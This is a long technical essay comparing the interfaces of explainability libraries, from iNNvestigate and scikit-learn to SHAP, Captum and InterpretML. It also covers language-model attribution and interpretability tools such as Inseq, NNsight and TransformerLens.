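Alber compared iNNvestigate with the LRP toolbox on VGG-16, using three algorithms on 512 images and averaging over ten runs. When both ran on the same workstation without a GPU, iNNvestigate was up to 29 times faster. It was up to 510 times faster when it used a GPU and the toolbox did not.

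The figure of 29 compares the software more fairly, because much of the 510 may come from the hardware. Both are maximums, measured by iNNvestigate's lead developer against a single rival. But even the smaller figure could cut a five-minute wait to about ten seconds, which matters to someone trying several methods.

Setup took up to three times as long as with the toolbox because iNNvestigate first has to compile the backward calculation. Alber found that the faster runs made up for the delay after a few images. The delay is also a practical reason to have an analyzer object, which keeps the compiled calculation. A user who applies one analyzer to a thousand images waits for setup once, while a function that started from scratch each time would repeat it for every image.

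### Why "analyze"?

Alber and colleagues chose the neutral term "analyzing" for the last step and left interpretation to the user. They deliberately avoided "explaining", the obvious choice, and "interpreting" because the methods rest on different assumptions and have different goals, and those words could suggest more than an algorithm delivers.

Kindermans and colleagues divide the methods into three groups by the kind of result they produce. A gradient describes the function, or how the output responds to small changes. PatternNet estimates the signal, the part of the input that the network detected. PatternAttribution and LRP give attributions. In iNNvestigate, the same call returns all of these results in the same shape. This is also true of two trivial analyzers, `input`, which returns the input unchanged, and `random`, which returns noise.

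"Explain" would have been too strong a claim, but users can't tell from "analyze" which kind of result they have. According to the README, the library is meant to make the methods easy to use, not to explain their concepts and assumptions, and users are referred to the original papers. That is reasonable advice for researchers but less realistic for a physician or a biologist, who may have chosen the library to avoid that reading. Alber and colleagues did not test whether the neutral word "analyze" made anyone more careful, and Alber's chapter went back to calling the methods "explanation methods".

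### The two interfaces side by side

| Element | scikit-learn | iNNvestigate, version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the object | Settings only | Trained model, method and settings |
| Learning from data | `fit(X, y)` | `fit(X)`, needed by two methods and empty for the rest |
| What it learns | Coefficients, trees and so on | Patterns, for those two methods |
| Applying it | `predict(X)` returns a label for each input | `analyze(X)` returns an array shaped like each input |
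| Correct answers | Labels `y` | **No counterpart** |
| Grading | `score(X, y)` | **No counterpart** |
| Combining objects | Pipelines and meta-estimators | Wrappers |
| Choosing settings | Grid search | **No counterpart** |

In scikit-learn, settings $\theta$ and training data $D$ produce a model, $A_\theta(D)=f$. In iNNvestigate, the finished model takes the place of the data:

$$E_\theta(f)=e$$

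where $E_\theta$ is the attribution method with its settings and $e$ is the function that turns an input into scores. For most methods nothing is left to learn, which is why `fit` is usually empty. The pattern methods are the exception, since they need both the model and data, $E_\theta(f,D)=e$. LIME also fits a model, and Alber's LIME script even uses a scikit-learn regression for it, but it fits a new one for each input. In this interface, that step would belong inside `analyze`.

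A bigger difference is that the output of `analyze` can't be checked against correct answers. People can label a photograph as a cat and compare that label with the output of `predict`, but nobody can supply the correct score for every pixel. `analyze` is closer to scikit-learn's `transform`, which also turns one array into another.

Without correct answers, there is no natural `score` and therefore no counterpart to grid search. Alber writes that "no clear selection metric exists" for the settings of explanation methods, although changing them can alter a heatmap drastically. Domain experts can pick the settings whose results look best, but Alber suspects they would favour heatmaps that confirm what they already believe. The library does include one numerical test, perturbation analysis, as a separate tool.

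iNNvestigate therefore copied the parts of scikit-learn that make software easy to run. It could not copy the part that shows users whether the result is any good. A beginner who picks a poor algorithm in scikit-learn can at least see a low accuracy. In iNNvestigate, a beginner who picks a poor method sees a heatmap.

### What became of iNNvestigate

Version 2.0.0 of iNNvestigate moved the library to TensorFlow 2, the new version of the framework underneath Keras. According to the changelog, this release "temporarily" removed PatternNet and PatternAttribution, the two methods that needed `fit`. Version 2.0.1 then deleted the leftover `fit` code, so "fit and analyze" became just "analyze". In August 2022, a user asked the project to restore PatternAttribution, but the README for version 2.1.2, the latest on the project's release list, still describes PatternNet as unavailable.

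The same README includes an instruction to switch off eager execution, TensorFlow 2's normal way of running each operation immediately. This takes one line of code, but a beginner is unlikely to guess it. But the developers also added tests to check that version 2 gives the same attributions as version 1.0.9, since an update could otherwise change people's heatmaps without their noticing. In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, listed about 1,300 stars for the project and a last code change in April.

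Adrian Hill, who published the version 2 releases, also presented *ExplainableAI.jl*, a package for the Julia programming language (Hill, 2022). It keeps the word `analyze` and the wrappers but has no `fit` step. The package's *Basic API* shows that `analyze` returns an object of type `Explanation`, a word that Alber and colleagues avoided. Unlike a bare array, the object records which method produced the numbers, which output they concern and whether to draw them as an attribution or a sensitivity, so it stores some of what iNNvestigate left users to remember.

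Zennit, a library for the PyTorch framework, keeps the idea of matching rules to layers. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021), co-written by three of iNNvestigate's developers, calls iNNvestigate easy to apply but hard to customise with new rules or combinations of rules. Alber had hoped to serve both non-experts and researchers developing new methods, but by this account iNNvestigate worked better for people who used the existing methods unchanged.

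## How do other explanation libraries divide the work?

A user of iNNvestigate supplies a trained network and the name of a method, and gets back an array of scores. In some other libraries, the user chooses the baseline and target for each explanation, while in others the software does. Their output ranges from a plain array to an object that draws its own plots.

### One prediction in three interfaces

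Suppose that a trained classifier uses census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and a user wants to know which features lowered one person's score. With the SHAP library, which specialises in Shapley values, this takes two lines:

```python
explainer = shap.Explainer(model, X_train)
explanation = explainer(X_test[:1])
```

The first line takes the model and some background data, in this case the training inputs. SHAP picks an algorithm to suit the model, unless the user names one, and returns an explainer. The second line applies the explainer to one person's data and returns an `Explanation` object, which holds the scores, the inputs and the model's average output on the background data.

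Captum, Meta's library for the PyTorch framework, has a separate class for each method:

```python
ig = IntegratedGradients(network)
scores = ig.attribute(person, baselines=reference, target=1)
```

Here the model has to be a neural network, because Integrated Gradients needs derivatives. The user passes the input, the baseline and the target to `attribute`, and `target=1` selects the output for the higher income group. According to Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the call returns a tensor (PyTorch's kind of array) of the same size as the input. It can also return the difference between the sum of the scores and the change in output they should add up to. Other methods also use `attribute`, so a user can switch to Feature Ablation, which replaces one feature at a time, by changing the class name.

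In OmniXAI, a library from the software company Salesforce, the user names the methods in text:

```python
explainer = TabularExplainer(
    explainers=["lime", "shap"], mode="classification",
    data=train_data, model=model,
    preprocess=transformer.transform)
explanations = explainer.explain(X=test_data[:1])
```

This runs both LIME and SHAP, and a few more lines open a dashboard that shows the results together. The setup is longer than in the other two libraries. According to Salesforce's *OmniXAI*, the user has to put the data in the library's own `Tabular` format and supply a function that turns it into the numbers the model accepts. This extra setup lets the explanations refer to "occupation" as one feature, even if the model receives it as a dozen columns of zeros and ones.

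### What happened to "fit"

None of these three examples has a `fit` step. InterpretML, a library from Microsoft, has one for its glassbox models. The main glassbox model, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), is an estimator much like those in scikit-learn. The user calls `fit(X_train, y_train)`, then `explain_global()` to see what the model learned overall or `explain_local(X_test[:1])` to see how it made a single prediction.

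Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, give the model's form as

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve that the software learns for one feature, each $f_{ij}$ covers a pair of features, and $g$ converts between the model's sum and the predicted quantity. To make a prediction, the software looks up one number for each curve and pair and adds them. The same numbers are the explanation, so the explanation is exact and the user has no attribution method or baseline to choose. Users can also edit the model. For example, the line `ebm.monotonize("Age", increasing=True)` in InterpretML's *Interpretable Classification* changes the curve for age so that it never falls.

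But users have to replace their existing model with EBM. Nori and colleagues compared EBM with four other kinds of model on five datasets, scoring each on how well it ranked positive cases above negative ones, with 1 as perfect. On the census data, EBM scored 0.928, the same as the boosted-tree library LightGBM, while logistic regression scored 0.907. On credit fraud, EBM scored 0.975, slightly below the 0.981 of XGBoost, another boosted-tree library. The developers ran these tests themselves, on tables of at most 30 features, and the results don't help someone with an image network.

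For existing models, InterpretML has wrapper classes that pass the work to another library. In InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations*, the user creates `ShapKernel(blackbox_model, X_train)` and then calls `explain_local`, as with EBM.

Alibi, from the company Seldon, also has a `fit` step, but uses it to prepare an explainer for a model that the user has already trained. In Seldon's manual, the user creates a Tree SHAP explainer (a fast version of SHAP for decision trees), fits it and then calls `explain`. Integrated Gradients has no `fit` step in Alibi, and its baselines go into the `explain` call. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.shap_wrappers* imports `fit` from a separate parent class, `FitMixin`, which only the methods that need it inherit. This misleads users less than iNNvestigate's empty `fit`, but they have to check whether a method needs the step before switching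 to that method.

The functions in scikit-learn's own `inspection` module take a fitted estimator and return a result directly, without an explainer object. `permutation_importance(model, X_test, y_test)` shuffles the values of each feature in turn and records how much the model's score falls. It needs the correct labels because it measures the effect on accuracy or another score. The result is global, so it can't show why the classifier gave one person a low score. *VitrAI* (Hanussek, Kötter and colleagues, 2021) describes a website that demonstrates explanation methods to non-specialists. The site includes permutation importance alongside LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation because practitioners can use it readily, although the paper calls it "rather rudimentary".

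The R package innsight has three steps: convert, run and plot. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, demonstrate them on a network that predicts daily bicycle rentals:

```r
conv <- convert(model)
result <- run_deepshap(conv, bike[1:20, -1], data_ref = bike[, -1])
plot(result)
```

`convert` makes a copy of the network in the R version of torch, so later steps work the same way whichever of three R packages the user trained it in. Each method has its own function, such as `run_deepshap` or `run_intgrad`. These functions create objects internally, but R users can ignore that and call them like ordinary functions.

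| Library | The user first supplies | The user adds for each explanation | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Model and background data | Inputs | Object with scores, inputs and average output |
| Captum | Model | Inputs, baseline and target | Tensor of scores |
| InterpretML (EBM) | Training data and labels | Inputs | Object with data and plots |
| InterpretML (wrappers) | Model and background data | Inputs | Object with data and plots |
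| Alibi | Model, plus background data through `fit` for some methods | Inputs, plus baselines for some methods | Object with scores and settings |
| OmniXAI | Model, data, method names and a conversion function | Inputs and, optionally, a target | One explanation per method |
| innsight | Model, which `convert` copies | Inputs and reference data | Object with scores and plots |
| scikit-learn (permutation importance) | Nothing | Model, inputs and labels | Average importance and spread for each feature |

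### Choosing a method by class or by name

Identifying methods by text names makes it easy to run several, since a program can loop over the names or read them from a settings file, but it makes setting each method's options harder. In Captum, the user passes `n_steps` directly to Integrated Gradients, so a code editor can list the valid arguments and Python raises an error if the user misspells one. In OmniXAI, options go into a dictionary called `params`, which contains a smaller dictionary for each method, so an editor can't tell which entries are valid.

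Names also become awkward when someone wants to use the same method more than once. In Salesforce's image example, the user runs Grad-CAM, a heatmap method for image networks, with two layers and two target labels. The user lists the method as `"gradcam#0"` to `"gradcam#3"`, then passes the layers in one dictionary when creating the explainer and the labels in another when calling it.

In SHAP, users can pass the name of an algorithm as text to `shap.Explainer`, or create the specialised class themselves if they need finer control. This seems a good compromise for a library with many beginners, although it means there are two ways to do the same thing.

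### When to supply the baseline

In SHAP, users supply background data when they create the explainer, so every explanation from that object has the same point of comparison and two people's scores are easier to compare. In Captum, users pass a baseline with each call, so it can differ for each input. For example, a bank could compare a customer's application with the same customer's application from last year. The baseline also appears next to the input in the code, where a colleague can see it. But users have to remember to pass it every time, and if they forget, Captum uses zeros.

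Libraries can take the same argument in different places, even for the same method. For Integrated Gradients, Captum and Alibi take the baseline in the call, while OpenXAI Project takes it in the constructor, so someone who switches to or from OpenXAI Project has to relearn where it goes.

### Who picks the target

Captum makes the user choose which output to explain. According to its *FAQ*, if a model has several outputs per input, the user must specify a target, which can be one class for the whole batch or a different class for each input. The user also has to know which number stands for which class, because a wrong number produces a valid explanation of the wrong class.

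OmniXAI's image explainers explain the top prediction by default. In Salesforce's example this is "bull mastiff", and the user has to pass label 281 to explain "tiger cat" instead. This default saves a lot of trouble when there are a thousand classes, but it would be riskier for a loan model with two. A positive score would mean "towards approval" for applicants the model approves and "towards rejection" for the others, so averaging the scores over all applicants would make no sense.

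SHAP computes scores for every output the model returns. This avoids guessing wrong about which output the user wants explained, but the user still has to choose one when drawing a plot.

### An array or an object

SHAP used to return bare arrays and still can. SHAP's *Migrating to the new "Explanation" API* shows the old and new calls on a small XGBoost model trained on 100 people from the census data. For a 27-year-old, the old call returns twelve scores, which sum to −2.60. The new call also returns the average output, −2.70. Adding the two gives the model's output for this person:

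$$f(x)=-2.70-2.60=-5.30$$

The units are still missing. XGBoost's raw output is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the higher income. An output of −5.30 means a probability of about 0.5%, and −2.70 means about 6%. The `Explanation` object has fields for feature names, error estimates and computing time, but SHAP's current reference lists no field for the algorithm or the units. The migration guide mentions the background dataset as part of the object, but the reference lists no field for that either. The `data` field holds the inputs that the user asked about.

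Alibi records more. Its Tree SHAP explanations include the explainer's name, the algorithm variant, the settings and the output type. But the output type in the example is `'raw'`, which is only useful to someone who knows what that model's raw output means.

The plots in innsight include a small box that deals with part of this problem. In Koenen and Wright's example of one cold day in the bicycle data, the box shows a prediction of 0.2994 (in units of 10,000 bicycles), scores that sum to −0.1416, and the value they should sum to, also −0.1416. So the network predicted 2,994 rentals, 1,416 below its point of comparison, which must be 4,410. Koenen and Wright give the average as 4,504, probably because innsight compares the prediction with the model's average prediction on a sample of 100 days, not with the average over all the data. Few readers would notice this difference without the box.

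Bare arrays do have the advantage that other programs can use them directly. A researcher who wants to average or plot the scores in an unusual way doesn't have to learn how a new object works. SHAP's object still allows this by storing the array in `.values`.

### The case against one interface

A shared interface can hide differences in what the scores mean. By default, SHAP's class for tree models, `TreeExplainer`, explains the probabilities of both classes for a scikit-learn random forest, but a single log-odds value for XGBoost or LightGBM. A score of 0.4 from the random forest adds 40 percentage points to the probability. The same score from XGBoost multiplies the odds by about 1.5, which raises a probability of 50% to about 60% but one of 5% only to about 7%. The random forest's array of scores also has an extra dimension for the classes. SHAP can also explain XGBoost's probabilities,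 but only if users supply background data.

The differences are greater across methods. Innsight, like iNNvestigate, puts gradients and attributions behind similar calls, although the values in a plain gradient don't sum to any particular quantity. Innsight's connection weights method has a `run_` function and a plot like the others, but it multiplies the weights along each path through the network and, in its basic form, ignores the input.

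A shared method name can also mean different things for different explainers. In XAI-Lib's *xailib package*, every explainer has a `fit` method. For LIME on tabular data, it takes the training data and the name of the column to predict. For LIME on text, it takes the class names, and for Grad-CAM, it takes the network layers to examine. Users can't apply what they learned about `fit` in one method to another, so the shared name helps them very little.

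Another objection is that a beginner who needs to change one setting has to learn two interfaces instead of one. InterpretML's wrapper for Kernel SHAP accepts any additional arguments and, according to InterpretML, passes them to the SHAP library. A similar library, scikit-explain, has one dictionary for SHAP's options and another for LIME's, and its *ExplainToolkit API* refers users to the original libraries for details.

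Finally, libraries differ in how they handle features that only some methods have. Scikit-explain leaves such features out, covering regression and two-class problems but not classifiers with more than two classes. XAI-Lib includes them by giving every explanation five functions, for feature scores, rules, counterfactual rules, similar examples and contrasting examples. A function often returns `None` because the method doesn't supply that kind of result. Most of XAI-Lib's image explainers return an array instead of the shared explanation object.

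Calibrated Explanations, which has its own explanation methods, is removing ten ways to access LIME and SHAP from its core as part of an "API-bloat removal program".

### What the defenders reply

Like iNNvestigate's developers, Nori and colleagues argue that users have to compare methods to find a suitable one. They made ease of comparison a design principle of InterpretML, so they gave it a uniform, scikit-learn-style interface. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* gives the same reason for a uniform interface and adds that a shared call makes it easy to switch methods.

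Some practitioners want more uniformity. In a tutorial on SHAP for tree models, the Dutch bank ING lists the different interface for scikit-learn models as one of the library's drawbacks. Separate libraries also wouldn't remove the confusion about what the explanation values mean. Someone who used one package for random forests and another for XGBoost would still get probabilities from one and log-odds from the other, and would be less likely to find a page that explains the difference.

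A shared interface can also preserve differences between results. Interpret-Community guarantees a basic explanation object and adds properties where they apply, such as expected values for SHAP or class information for a classifier. Another of InterpretML's principles is that users can take any component without the rest of the framework, so people who need more than a wrapper offers can bypass it.

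The defenders of a uniform interface are right about the function calls, since users gain nothing from learning seven names for the same action. Their argument that it helps users compare explanations is weaker, because it assumes that the results are comparable. InterpretML can show several explanations in one dashboard, but if one is in log-odds and another in probabilities, the lengths of their bars can't be compared. To make comparison easy, the interface would also have to show what each set of scores adds up to and in what units, as Innsight's box mostly does with three numbers.

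### Upkeep

An explanation library depends on the framework that runs the model, and a wrapper depends on the explanation library as well. A change at any level can break everything above it. When Hanussek and colleagues built their website, some existing toolkits lacked methods they wanted or presented explanations inconsistently. Others, including iNNvestigate and IBM's AI Explainability 360, didn't support TensorFlow 2 models at the time. The team warned that developers might have to retrain existing models to make them compatible. The explanations would then describe the retrained model instead of the one in use, which would partly defeat their purpose.

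Changes in SHAP itself have had similar effects. According to SHAP's *Release notes*, version 0.45.0 (March 2024) began returning one array instead of a list of arrays for models with several outputs. The expression `shap_values[1]`, which used to give every person's scores for class 1, now gives the second person's scores for every class. A script that used this expression could keep running and produce nonsense.

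InterpretML's developers had to adapt their wrapper, and their *Releases* include the fix. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret* dates that version to 16 March 2024, eight days after SHAP's release. The same version dropped one model from the documentation because the package behind it no longer seemed to have active maintainers. BCG X's *Source code for facet.explanation.base._base* supports both the old and the new SHAP calls, since its users may have either version. The *Release notes* for one commercial hosting product warn that saved Kernel SHAP explainers don't work with SHAP 0.46.

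Alibi's wrapper around SHAP is relatively fragile because it imports a module named `_legacy`, and a leading underscore in Python means that outside code shouldn't rely on the module. Innsight avoids some of these problems by copying the user's network into its own format, so its methods don't have to deal with Keras directly. Its developers still have to maintain a converter for each supported package, and each converter accepts only certain types of layer.

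SHAP, InterpretML and scikit-learn are all maintained in 2026. SHAP had releases in March and May. The May version, 0.52.0, has a rewritten connection to the library's compiled code, and its release notes credit two human contributors and the account of an AI model, Claude. InterpretML added support for Python 3.14 in March with version 0.7.7, according to the project's release notes, as reposted in NewReleases' *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7* (2026).

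It is less clear whether Captum, Alibi, OmniXAI and innsight are still maintained. Captum's website has a 2026 copyright notice, but that is weak evidence that anyone is fixing bugs, and a manual can stay online for years after work on the code has stopped. Before choosing one of these libraries, a user should check the date of its last release and try it with the installed version of PyTorch, TensorFlow or R.

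## Does the same interface work for language models?

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To produce more text, the software picks a token, adds it to the input and runs the model again.

For a classifier, an attribution has one score per feature. For generated text, *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) describes a matrix $A$ whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the importance of input token $i$ for output token $j$. Each output token also becomes an input for the ones after it, so the list of features grows as the model generates text. The paper's Python library, also called Inseq, takes many of its methods from Captum, which added its own support for language models in version 0.7.

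### Choosing the features

Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, use a short prompt that begins "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer" and breaks off after the words "His personal interests include". Suppose a user wants to know which facts about Dave make a model continue with golf, hiking and cooking. In Captum, the code looks like this:

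```python
method = LLMAttribution(FeatureAblation(model), tokenizer)
features = TextTemplateFeature(
    "{} lives in {}, {} and is a {}. {} personal interests include",
    ["Dave", "Palm Coast", "FL", "lawyer", "His"],
    baselines=["Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor", "Her"])
scores = method.attribute(features,
    target="playing golf, hiking, and cooking.")
```

Most of this code defines the features, because single tokens are often poor features. A tokenizer can split "spending" into "sp" and "ending", and replacing "Palm" but not "Coast" would probably produce the name of a city that doesn't exist. The template therefore marks five phrases as features and keeps the other words fixed. The user also supplies a replacement for each phrase, or a list or function from which Captum can draw replacements, such as common first names.

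Sensible replacements can still produce odd sentences when the software swaps them in one at a time. Changing only the city can produce "Seattle, FL", and changing only the pronoun can pair "Dave" with "her". Miglani and colleagues suggest grouping the city with the state and the name with the pronoun. Captum then replaces each pair together and gives it one score.

In Inseq, the grouping comes after the calculation:

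```python
model = inseq.load_model("gpt2", "integrated_gradients")
out = model.attribute(prompt,
    prompt + " playing golf, hiking, and cooking.")
out.show()
```

This is shorter because the user doesn't define any features. But a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers (768 in the smallest version of GPT-2), and a gradient method returns a score for each number. Inseq's "aggregators" merge these into one score per token, and can also merge the scores for word pieces into scores for whole words.

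One way to merge a token's scores is to add them, and another is to take their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. If a token had only two scores, 3 and −4, the sum would be −1 and the norm would be 5. The norm is never negative, so it can't show that "lawyer" made golf less likely. The sum keeps the sign, and with Integrated Gradients the merged scores still add up to the change in output. However, large scores of opposite sign can cancel out and make an important token look irrelevant. Sarti and colleagues used the norm in their own study of translation.

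*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer library with a simple setting for choosing tokens, words or sentences, with words as the default. The paper's comparison of libraries marks Captum and Inseq as having no such control. That is a little harsh, since users can group tokens in both with more code.

### Choosing the target

The output offers even more choices than the input. A user might want to explain one word, the whole continuation, or a continuation that the model didn't write. If the user gives Captum a target text $y$, it explains the logarithm of the probability that the model would write that text after the prompt $x$:

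$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens in $y$. This turns a sequence into a single number, so the ordinary attribution methods work again. Without a target text, Captum explains the continuation that the model finds most likely.

The single number can hide differences between the hobbies. Miglani and colleagues calculated Shapley values for each hobby separately. The last column below shows the sum of their scores for the three hobbies, calculated before rounding.

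| Feature | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 |

Palm Coast has the highest score for golf, at 1.08. A score above 1 must be in log-probability, so the city made golf about 2.9 times as likely as the replacements did. In the total, Palm Coast scores close to zero and "lawyer" dominates. Both readings are correct, but a user who saw only the total would conclude that the city hardly mattered. The scores for hiking are also conditional on the text already mentioning golf.

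Interpreto shows the matrix one column at a time. The user clicks on an output word, and the software highlights the input words that influenced it. This is easy to read, though a user who clicks on only one word could miss an opposite pattern in the next one.

Inseq can also explain a contrast, such as why the model wrote "golf" instead of "cooking". It then attributes the difference between the two probabilities. Words like "interests include" probably make every hobby more likely, and taking the difference removes much of that shared effect.

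Users can make Inseq explain any text by forcing the model to generate it token by token. Sarti and colleagues warn that this method has limitations when the text is very unlike what the model would write. Poché and colleagues recommend generating the text first and then passing it in as the target.

### The cost of each call

Feature Ablation needs the original prompt and one altered prompt per feature, which makes six versions of the Dave prompt. Exact Shapley values need every combination of features, or $2^5=32$ versions. If each word and punctuation mark were a feature, there would be 16 features and 65,536 versions. Grouping therefore reduces the computation needed and makes the explanation easier to read.

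In Inseq, grouping afterwards doesn't save any of this work. Inseq also explains the output one token at a time, so a slow method has to run again for each token. One of its examples uses Integrated Gradients with 300 steps. At that setting, a ten-token continuation takes about 3,000 gradient calculations, each through the whole model. Users can limit the calculation to part of the output, or load the model with less precise numbers to save memory.

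In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) propose handling long inputs by starting with large pieces of text and moving on to smaller ones. They focus on algorithms whose number of model calls grows in proportion to the number of pieces. Their framework also includes "scalarizers", functions that turn output text into a number. They tried several, and the user of such a framework has to choose one as well as an attribution method.

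### Reading the model's internal values

Attribution connects the prompt to the output without showing what happens in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study those intermediate steps, mainly through activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. One technique, activation patching, is much like occlusion but changes activations inside the model instead of the prompt. Researchers copy an activation from one run into another and measure how the output changes. For example, they could run the Dave prompt with "doctor" in place of "lawyer", copy an activation for "doctor" into the original run, and see whether "golf" becomes less likely.

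To do this, the software has to find the activation. Most open language models run on code from Hugging Face, a company that distributes models, and the parts have different names in different models. GPT-2's layers are in `model.transformer.h`, while Llama's are in `model.model.layers`. Here is how three libraries read what enters layer 6 of GPT-2:

```python
# TransformerLens 2
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)
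state = cache["blocks.6.hook_resid_pre"]

# NNsight
with model.trace(prompt):
    state = model.transformer.h[6].input.save()

# nnterp
with model.trace(prompt):
    state = model.layers_input[6].save()
```

The first two versions of TransformerLens rewrote every model into one common form. The same line of code worked for GPT-2 and Llama, but someone had to program each new architecture by hand, and the rewritten model could differ slightly from the original. By default, the library also rearranged the model's weights to make some analyses easier.

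TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports errors in the raw output scores of Mixtral, a model that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. With half-precision numbers, the errors had a standard deviation of about 0.002. An error of that size changes the odds between two tokens by about 0.2%, which hardly matters for finding the most likely word but could matter in an experiment that looks for very small effects. Mixtral is especially vulnerable to numerical error because a tiny error can send a token to a different expert, which makes the error much larger.

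**NNsight** leaves the model's original code unchanged. The user writes ordinary Python inside a `with` block, and the library runs it at the right points in the model's computation. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) found little difference in speed between NNsight and TransformerLens once a model was loaded. Patching Llama-3.1-8B took about a third of a second in each. Loading it took 21 seconds in TransformerLens and 6 in NNsight, probably because TransformerLens had to convert the weights. With the setting `remote=True`, NNsight runs the experiment on a shared service called NDIF, so people can study models too large for their own computers.

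NNsight's users have to learn the names in each model, and their code depends on details that Hugging Face can change. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that Llama and Qwen layers began to return a plain array instead of a tuple (a fixed list of objects) in version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library. Code that took the first item of the tuple would then get the first prompt in the batch. Many experiments went wrong without an error message, much like the scripts that broke when SHAP changed its output format. Users should still print the model to find out which form a part returns, according to the current page for nnsight, whose version 0.8.4 came out in November 2026.

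NNsight also delays the calculation. It discards values from inside the block afterwards unless the user marks them with `.save()`, which a beginner can easily forget to do.

**nnterp** is a thin layer over NNsight that renames the parts, so `model.layers_input[6]` works for more than 50 model variants and always returns the array itself. When loading a model, nnterp also checks, for example, that the arrays have the expected shape and that changing an activation changes the output. These checks caught the version 4.54 problem on the first day. Dumas describes them as sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs. nnterp's access to attention probabilities (how much each token draws on the others) is particularly fragile because it can depend on the name of a variable deep in Hugging Face's code.

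TransformerLens no longer rewrites models. Version 3.0, announced in April (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*), wraps the Hugging Face code and uses a short adapter for each architecture. Larson calls the old design "beautiful" in theory, but says support for new models lagged behind the field and any difference between a rewritten model and the original could cause bugs. The library now supports 48 architectures, up from about two dozen model families in version 2.0, and tests each adapter's output against the original model.

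| Library | Runs the original code | Same names across models | Work for a new architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 2 | No | Yes | Rewrite the model |
| NNsight | Yes | No | Usually none |
| nnterp | Yes | Yes | Sometimes a list of names |
| TransformerLens 3 | Yes | Yes | Write an adapter |

The change is good evidence that wrapping works better than rewriting, since the people who gave up rewriting had the most experience with it. However, existing users who update only the loading line could get different activations from the same prompt because, according to TransformerLens's migration guide, version 3 no longer rearranges the weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The two libraries also now have different standard names. For example, nnterp's `layers_input[6]` is `blocks.6.hook_in` in TransformerLens 3.

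None of these libraries can inspect the internals of a model whose weights are secret, which rules out the strongest commercial models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer access to a model's internals without revealing its weights.

### How much of scikit-learn's pattern is left?

The shared verb, `attribute`, works well for text, and both Captum and Inseq use it. In Inseq, the user can switch methods by giving a different method name. Captum's methods are less interchangeable. Switching from Feature Ablation to Integrated Gradients requires a different wrapper and a different class for the features, and the user also has to name the layer that turns tokens into numbers.

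Attribution methods can give different answers even when they are easy to swap. Sarti and colleagues had a model translate Turkish sentences about 49 occupations into English. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and the model chose "she" only five times. They then tested whether the occupation word got a higher attribution score for occupations whose real workforce was further from an equal split between men and women. Two gradient methods found a weak but statistically significant correlation (0.25 and 0.22), while Integrated Gradients did not (0.09). A researcher who tried only one of the three could have reached a different conclusion about the model depending on which one they used.

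Scikit-learn's table of data, with its columns set in advance, mostly doesn't carry over to language models, because a prompt has no columns until someone decides what counts as a feature. A language model also doesn't give a single prediction, so the user or the library has to choose a number to use instead.

Interpreto uses a table and a `fit` method, as scikit-learn does, to search for "concepts", which are recurring patterns in a model's activations. It collects activations from many texts into an array with a row for each token, and the user calls `explainer.fit(activations)`. In one example, Poché and colleagues did this with 100 news articles and a small model in under three minutes, then had another language model label the patterns. The familiar interface made the patterns easy to find, but they were still hard to interpret. The labels included "Entity Names", "Entity References"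 and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities", which are hard to tell apart.

### Tests with newcomers

There is little evidence on whether these tools help beginners. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a tool for comparing explanations of text models, had 20 people rate its usability, but only two of those with less experience in language processing had used similar tools before. Usability ratings also don't show whether people understood the results.

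*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) did test understanding. ELIA is a web application that uses Inseq to draw attribution heatmaps and adds explanations written by an AI model. Eighteen computer science students tried it and answered three multiple-choice questions on each of its three pages. Novices got 95% right and experts 100%. Everyone had the written explanations, so the study can't show how much they helped, and the questions may have been easy. The students gave the attribution heatmap a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest rating in the study, which suggests that a short call like Inseq's can still produce a picture that confuses people.

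*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) began with a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students used NDIF to try the logit lens, a technique that shows which word a model would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One looked for gender stereotypes and saw "steward" rank highly as the female counterpart of "pilot" in several middle layers, but didn't know how to draw a general conclusion from it. The students could ask questions and write single prompts, but had more trouble chaining Python calls and designing an experiment that covered many prompts.

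The team then built PatchLens, a website where people patch activations by dragging one cell of a grid onto another. In a test with 61 non-experts, 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer, a popular teaching tool. PatchLens users also reported less mental effort, but the comparison of what the two groups learned was inconclusive. Removing the code seems to have made people more willing to experiment, but because both groups used websites, the study can't show whether a simpler code library would have helped the philosophers.

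## What do default settings decide for the user?

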